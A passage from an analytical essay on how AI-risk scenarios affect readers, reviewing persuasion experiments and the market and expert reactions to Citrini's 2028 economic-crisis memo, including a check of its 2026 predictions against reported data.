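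It can still be reasonable to raise an estimate after reading a detailed story. Someone who learns from the story that earthquakes can cause floods should now consider floods in general more likely. The mistake is to rate the detailed version as more likely than the general one. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made fewer such errors when asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. A scenario writer could likewise estimate how many of 100 possible futures include a deep recession, and how many of those follow the path in the story.

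A disclaimer may not be enough. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to assess imaginary companies from a single analyst's recommendation, which sometimes came with a short story. Participants then learned whether the analyst had been describing that company or a different one. If it was a different one, they should have gone back to their starting guess.

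After a bare recommendation, participants ended up about 1 percentage point away from it on average. After a story, they ended up 4.2 points away and were more confident. The effect persisted even when participants knew before reading that the story was about another company. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the stories with more neutral ones.

Citrini describes its memo as a scenario rather than a prediction, but readers who accept this may still be unable to set the story aside. The analogy with the stories about the wrong company is loose, because those stories contained no relevant information, while a scenario may contain good arguments that ought to change a reader's mind.

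### A distant risk in the reader's own life

A scenario might also affect people more if it were set in their own lives. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system to test this for two policy risks, neither about AI. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. The system writes an opening in which the event begins to affect them, predicts the consequences and arranges them into a plot. Participants continue the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggests ways to finish their sentences.

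In each experiment a second group read a story by experts, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Psychological closeness, a part of worry, measured how relevant and how easy to imagine the risk felt. The differences are in standard deviations:

| | Science funding | Attack on satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,007 | 894 |
| Personal story | A 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to training grants | A cyberattack on satellites disrupts the participant's day |
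| Experts' story | An immunotherapy cures a girl's cancer | An attack disrupts everyday life |
| Closeness, compared with the experts' story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the experts' story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy views much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had firmer views about science funding because it had received about 30 times as much news coverage. People who knew less about science funding also changed their views more. A scenario about gradual disempowerment might similarly change readers' views more than one about killer robots, since fewer readers have already made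 up their minds about it.

The science-funding comparison changes the content as well as the form, because one story is about a cure and the other about a delay. The satellite stories match better, but one group wrote and the other read, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a personal setting from the effect of writing. The researchers also measured everything immediately, and they didn't test recall or ask how likely the events were.

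The satellite experiment used a story about one person's day. Among participants who said what had worked, about a third mentioned discovering how much they depended on satellites, often for card payments. Their comments are useful for anyone writing about systems that people rarely notice.

But some participants lost sight of the policy. In the science-funding experiment, 13% of complaints came from people who had concentrated on their own predicament. In the satellite experiment, 17% of complaints were that the story didn't explain how the attack caused the disruption or how better security could prevent it. This resembles the weakness Iyengar found in television reports about single cases. The detail of a 14-month wait helped some people picture the problem, but others found it hard to believe.

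### Jobs, children and extinction

Experiments on AI risk mostly compare message topics. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for a project involving the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that produced the five futures with two endings each. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about extinction had the least in every demographic group.

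Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. *AI 2027*, they write, suffers from the second problem, because its events feel unrealistic to readers who don't grasp how quickly exponential growth adds up. These are reasonable guesses, but ranking topics doesn't test them, and it can't show whether extinction would do better as a story or as a statistic.

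The result matters for any comparison between existing scenarios. Citrini's memo, for example, is about jobs, while *AI 2027* is about extinction. If readers of the memo were more eager to act, the topic alone could explain the difference, and it would be a mistake to credit the memo's system-level form.

Fabrizio Gilardi, Emma Hoes and their colleagues also varied the topic, in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about present harms such as discrimination, or about benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but people remained more worried about present problems. The experiments measured worry, and people who worry more about job losses may still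 consider extinction important.

### Changing only the date

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults a short text in which experts predict that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The topic was the same for every group, but the predicted year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group received no timeline.

According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the dates didn't significantly change support for retraining or a universal basic income, or when people expected jobs to disappear. The university's account of worry is inconsistent. The university reports slightly more anxiety with shorter timelines, but also that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly, perhaps because people found it more credible.

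A date therefore makes a scenario clearer but may not make readers act. However, the experiment varied when the technology would arrive, not when its harm would become irreversible. "After 2028 no law could prevent it" might have more effect than "Your job may go in 2030". In March 2024, the AI many people had seen was also much weaker than today's, so a two-year forecast may have seemed absurd.

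### From an opinion to a signature

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these AI experiments with a published sample size, and the one closest to system-level writing. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Most read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. The politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, fewer jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic version, and a combination of these in the balanced version. A control group read no statement.

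In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. General claims about the economy can evidently increase support for action without a story about someone losing their job. But each statement also included a promise of policies to match its forecast, which may account for some of the change.

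Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement lowered people's willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points, even though the balanced statement also made them more likely to want intervention. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did. An experiment that measures only stated intentions can greatly overestimate how many readers a scenario will move to act.

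All three statements are thematic, but they make different predictions. The experiment therefore shows that the content of a system-level text matters, but it can't show how such a text would compare with a story about one worker or company.

### Experts and volunteers

One small experiment did include a vivid AI scenario. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly gave AI experts one of four readings: an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about technology, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's near-future *Situational Awareness*, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts' agreement with nine statements about AI risk changed little, and Field found no significant difference between the readings.

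Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A standard rule gives the number of readers needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two texts:

readers per text = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²

With 22 readers, d is about 0.84, six times the average advantage of stories in Oschatz and Marker's analysis. Field's comparison of ratings before and after reading may have been somewhat more sensitive, but it could still have missed an effect of ordinary size. The four texts also differ in topic, author and argument, so even if one had clearly worked best, that wouldn't have shown that its form was responsible.

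*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among those who knew little about the topic, it rose by 12 points.

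The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. The event was also a talk and a discussion rather than a scenario. Nobody knows the correct probability, so the survey can't show whether the audience became more accurate. Researchers could at least check whether readers' estimates are consistent, by asking for the chance of extinction from any kind of AI and the chance of extinction by the route in the story. Readers who give a higher number for the second have been misled by the story.

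### An experiment still to run

None of these experiments compares an agent-centred AI scenario with a system-level one that has the same events, dates and outcome. Such an experiment could start with the two versions of the insurance story, in which an AI lab cuts its price and claims handlers lose their jobs. Both versions would have to include the same facts, or readers of one would know more than readers of the other.

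The experiment would need about 800 readers for each version to detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. A day or a week later, researchers could ask readers to explain why the jobs disappeared and score their answers with the causal graphs from the inflation study. Separate questions would ask how worried readers were, how likely they thought the story was, how likely they thought large job losses were in general, and which policies they supported. At the end, readers would be offered a real petition to measure how many were willing to act.

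## How readers and markets reacted to published scenarios

CitriniResearch published its memo, a system-level scenario about an economic crisis in 2028, on Sunday 22 February 2026. Readers could act on it within hours, and share prices fell when trading resumed on Monday. The timing doesn't establish that the memo caused the fall, because nobody can observe what investors would have done that Monday if Citrini had published nothing.

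### Two days of trading

The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 821.9 points, or 1.7%, on 23 February, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. The S&P 500, which covers far more companies, fell 1%. The Dow may have fallen further partly because it averages only 30 share prices, including those of IBM and American Express.

Rennison (2026) reported in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* that the S&P 500 rose 0.8% on Tuesday. That left it about 0.2% below its level before the memo. Some companies' shares moved much more. Expedia, which sells travel bookings, fell 7% and then rose 5%, while IBM fell 13% and recovered only 3%.

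Monday's falls don't follow the memo's list of victims very closely. The figure for IBM comes from City AM, and the others come from Fintool (2026), a financial-research vendor:

| Company | Does the memo mention it? | Change on 23 February |
|---|---|---|
| American Express | Yes | −7.7% |
| Salesforce | Yes | −5.3% |
| ServiceNow | Yes | −4.6% |
| Mastercard | Yes | −3.7% |
| IBM | No | −13.2% |
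| CrowdStrike | No | −10.1% |
| Zscaler | No | −9.9% |
| Intuit | No | −8.0% |

Some press coverage didn't clearly separate the companies named in the memo from others whose stocks fell. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, wrote that many stocks named in the memo had tanked, then immediately turned to Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, none of which is in it. Counting every large fall as a fall in a named company would exaggerate the memo's effect.

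The table doesn't rule out the memo as a cause of the falls, though. The memo's argument applies to software companies in general, so an investor who believed it had reason to sell Intuit too. Lists like Fintool's also tend to feature the stocks that fell most.

### Other reasons to sell

On the same Monday, Anthropic published a tool for modernising programs written in COBOL, an old language that banks still use widely. Shares in IBM, which sells the mainframes that run much of this software, had their worst day since 2000. Heise's *Nervous stock markets* reported that the shares lost more than 26% in February, which means they had already fallen roughly 15% that month before Monday's drop.

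Software companies had been falling for even longer. By Monday's close ServiceNow was down 35.1% for the year, and about 32% of that had gone before anyone read the memo. According to Rennison, one trading desk told clients that the "indiscriminate selling" resembled what it had seen for months.

Investors also had tariffs to worry about. The Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's, and he had imposed new ones under a different law. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman mentioned the tariffs and the risk of an American attack on Iran, and suggested that the memo "may have played a role" in the Dow's fall.

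Others were more confident that the memo contributed to the fall. DePorre (2026), a market commentator writing that afternoon, called it the primary reason for the selling. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) attributed most of the fall to the memo and some to tariffs. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the fall as "partly caused" by the memo. None of them offered a way to estimate how much each possible cause contributed.

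### An event study with the wrong benchmark

Economists would normally try to divide it with an event study, which estimates how a share usually moves with a benchmark and then looks for an unusual movement around a piece of news:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × benchmark return)

The constants a and b come from an earlier, quieter period. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, and the benchmark falls 4%, the share should fall 2%. If it falls 5% instead, the abnormal fall is 3%.

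Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, applied this method to 31 companies in the days around 24 February. Eight service companies that maintain old software, including IBM, had an average abnormal return of −6.4% over three days. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such software averaged −2.6%. Gong attributes the pattern to Anthropic's announcements but calls the analysis exploratory.

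The three days begin on Monday, when investors were also reacting to the memo. For Tuesday and Wednesday alone, Gong reports results of −0.9% for the service companies and +0.3% for the financial ones. Subtracting these from the three-day figures shows that nearly all of the abnormal fall came on Monday, so the dates can't be used to separate the effect of the COBOL tool from that of the memo.

Comparing companies doesn't isolate the memo's effect either. The benchmark is a group of seven software and infrastructure firms, including ServiceNow and Salesforce, both of which the memo names. Four of the seven fell 4.6% to 8% on Monday. The method subtracts any damage the memo did to the benchmark firms from the other firms' results. The financial group includes American Express and Capital One, which the memo names as losers, so the memo could have caused part of that group's fall.

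Minute-by-minute prices might help show what moved each stock. Investors could read the memo before trading opened on Monday, so if American Express fell early and IBM fell later, after Anthropic's announcement, that would suggest separate causes. But tariff news also arrived over the weekend, and investors don't always react promptly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) studies two Chinese AI models and finds that share prices moved mainly four to seven days after the release of R1, once outside analyses had circulated. There was also a lot of unrelated news in both periods it studies.

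The memo most plausibly affected the card companies' shares. It describes how AI assistants would avoid card fees and why American Express would also lose well-paid customers, while the COBOL tool is a less obvious reason to sell a card company. Anthropic's announcement better explains the fall in IBM's shares. The memo probably contributed to the fall in the market as a whole, which had mostly reversed by Tuesday evening.

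### What readers thought the memo claimed

The memo's central claim is that layoffs and falling consumer spending reinforce each other in a loop. Semafor retold this correctly in one sentence, and Heise's summary included it too. This is encouraging for system-level writing, since hardly any households in the inflation study by Andre and colleagues described a loop when explaining rising prices. However, journalists summarize with the text in front of them, while most readers have to rely on memory.

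Krugman, a Nobel-winning economist, wrote that Citrini hadn't stressed the replacement of workers and had argued instead that AI agents would replace middlemen such as DoorDash. The memo does have a long chapter on middlemen, but layoffs drive the crisis before and after it. Krugman also argued that AI could cause a recession only if the people and firms it hurt were deep in debt, and he saw no evidence of that. His post doesn't discuss the memo's chapters on loans to software companies and on mortgages, though he may have good reasons to reject them.

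His main objection is stronger. Like other critics of the memo, he expected lower prices to let other Americans spend more, and he couldn't think of a case where technology disrupted an industry and caused a general economic crisis.

Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, disputed the scenario's layoffs, telling an audience that AI is a tool that won't replace people and that he didn't expect unemployment to rise rapidly. He also said he hadn't read the report "deeply", so his remarks are better evidence of his views on AI than of what he took from the report.

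Jim Reid, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, thought the memo relied on narrative and emotion more than hard evidence. He complained of its "vibes-to-substance ratio", but added that it might still turn out to be right. Semafor reported that Joe Weisenthal of Bloomberg questioned whether the story was internally consistent but still found it worth thinking about.

Sympathetic readers often didn't treat the memo as a forecast. Li, in *How to Read "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" as a Leader*, thought it squeezed 10 to 20 years of change into a few and recommended it to executives as a stress test. The British government wants officials to use its five futures in a similar way.

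One commenter under the memo blamed "a few people no one asked anything of" who were building AI and getting rich from it, whereas Citrini had written that the real villain was time. The commenter may have got this idea from the memo itself, which describes protests outside AI companies and the fortunes of their founders. The commenter also imagined unemployment of 20–30%, two or three times the memo's figure.

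### What finance experts said

In March 2026 the Kent Clark Center, part of the University of Chicago's business school, asked its panel of finance experts whether, if AI produced a productivity boom in services over the next five years, the boom would "substantially reduce" the current stock-market value of firms where a large percentage of employees are white-collar. The center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* presents the question as a response to the same fears.

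| Answer | Share, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|
| Agree | 10% |
| Uncertain | 61% |
| Disagree | 21% |
| Strongly disagree | 8% |

Weighting by confidence gives more weight to experts who feel surer of their answers. Among those who took a side, about three quarters of the weighted answers were against the proposition. But "uncertain" was by far the most common answer, so it would be wrong to say that the experts rejected Citrini's scenario.

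The question is about share prices, so respondents weren't asked about most of the scenario, including unemployment, consumer spending and mortgages. A firm with many office workers could become more valuable by replacing them, even if the layoffs pushed the economy into recession. Someone who expected a recession could therefore disagree with the proposition, while someone who expected full employment could agree with it because new competitors might take the firm's customers.

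Anil Kashyap, an economist at the university, thought the memo showed large organisations responding far faster than is plausible. He invited people who work in one to ask whether their employer could change direction that quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same point about hospitals.

### The memo's record so far

Citrini dated its story so precisely that readers can already check the parts set in 2026. These are the figures available by early December:

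| In the memo | In reality |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 gets close to 8,000 by October | It closed at a record 7,818.95 on 6 October |
| The Nasdaq passes 30,000 by October | The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 27,599.79 on 6 October |
| Job openings fall below 5.5 million | 7.5 million in September and 7.7 million in October |
| There are about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening | About 0.9 in October |
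| Interest on ten-year government bonds starts falling from 4.3% towards 3.2% | 5.08% on 2 December |
| The unemployment rate doesn't jump | 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier |
| Wages rise more slowly than prices | Wages rose 3.0% in a year and prices 3.7% |

The share prices come from The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). The memo doesn't specify which Nasdaq index. The Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest companies on the exchange, stood at about 31,283 that day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822* (2026). The entry is therefore either correct or off by 8%, depending on the index.

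Citrini's scenario also had the S&P 500 peaking in October. By 2 December the index was at 7,401, about 5% below its 6 October record, based on figures in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). The date looks right so far, though a new record would make it wrong.

The memo did much worse on jobs. Job openings in October were the highest since May 2024, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Citrini expected openings to collapse in software, finance and consulting late in the year, but Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Layoffs stayed near historic lows.

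Unemployment is a weaker test because the memo gives no figure for 2026. Citrini wrote only that the headline rate "did not blow out", and the official rate in fact fell. However, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows about 120,000 fewer people in work than a year earlier. The rate fell partly because the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by about a million. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, unemployment fell from 2.9% to 2.4%, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of white-collar layoffs.

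The entry on wages is right, but probably for the wrong reason. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that inflation was outrunning pay that month. In the memo, pay lags because AI makes office workers less valuable. In the actual 2026 economy, war with Iran had raised oil prices, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. This also explains why bond yields rose when Citrini had them falling. A reader who checked only the wage figure would credit the memo's mechanism, which may have had little to do with why pay lagged.

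### What a miss shows

Citrini was certain that some of the memo's events wouldn't happen. It used the memo to explore what would follow if optimists about AI were right, so if AI progress had stalled, the absence of layoffs wouldn't have shown that its reasoning was wrong. But AI kept improving quickly in 2026, and companies invested heavily in it. The premise largely held, yet the layoffs that should have followed within months did not appear in the national figures.

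This counts against the memo's timeline more than against the loop it describes. Companies might still make the same cuts in 2028 or 2032. But the speed matters a great deal, because a slower decline would give workers time to retrain and Congress time to act.

A reader can work out how far to revise an estimate. Suppose someone gave Citrini's crisis a 10% chance in February. They also thought that job openings would drop sharply by late 2026 with a probability of 70% if the crisis was on its way and 10% if it wasn't. After openings failed to drop, the chance of the crisis becomes:

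(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 3.6%

The miss cuts the estimate by almost two thirds but still leaves a risk that a bank might want to prepare for. Other starting numbers would change the size of the drop, but the estimate would still fall. By the same reasoning, the correct entry on unemployment is weak evidence, because a rate that doesn't jump is about as likely without a coming crisis as with one.

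### A vice president and a news summary

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. In the scenario's race ending, fear of China leads to disaster. Readers could take this as a warning against racing, but those who remember the rivalry more clearly than the ending could cite the story in favour of developing AI faster.

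The title "AI 2027" caused a different problem, even after Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about what the year meant. More people see a date in a title than read a footnote about probabilities, and the date can lead readers to declare the whole scenario refuted on 1 January 2028.

The reception of *Gradual Disempowerment* was less dramatic. The Decoder's news summary, *Study warns*, explains the paper's main mechanism well, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as these come to rely on them less. It keeps the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment but omits all the paper's examples, including the Sydney chatbot, the tobacco companies and the governments funded by oil. Neither the summary nor the paper gives a date after which the loss becomes permanent.

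The policies in the summary are as general as the story. They include ways to measure disempowerment, limits on AI's influence through regulation, taxes and cultural norms, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. None of them is assigned to a particular government or agency. Vance could recognise his own government in *AI 2027*, but a minister who read about *Gradual Disempowerment* in The Decoder would have to work out which of these policies they were responsible for.

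Specialists misread the paper too. Jedlička criticized it for leaving out resistance, playing down its passage on strikes, votes and protests. Krugman's account of the memo has a similar gap, though both critics still had serious objections.

### Why reach isn't clarity

Citrini's memo drew millions of views, and some of its most prominent readers disagreed about the main cause in its story or hadn't read it closely. The view count can't show whether readers reached the mortgage chapter or could explain the next day why the layoffs never stopped.

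Timing also affects reach. Krugman compared the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which he thought had frightened Americans because the Depression and the threat of war had already put them on edge. Some media historians believe that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. Reporters may have overstated the memo's effect too, because one gripping document is an easier explanation for a bad Monday in the markets than a mixture of tariffs, COBOL and months of selling.

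The memo also had readers who could act on it immediately. An investor who found the passage on card fees plausible could sell American Express shares the same day, without following the rest of the argument. Someone persuaded by *Gradual Disempowerment* has nothing comparable to sell, and might need years to change a law or an institution. So only the memo could have affected share prices that day, even if both texts had explained their causes equally well.
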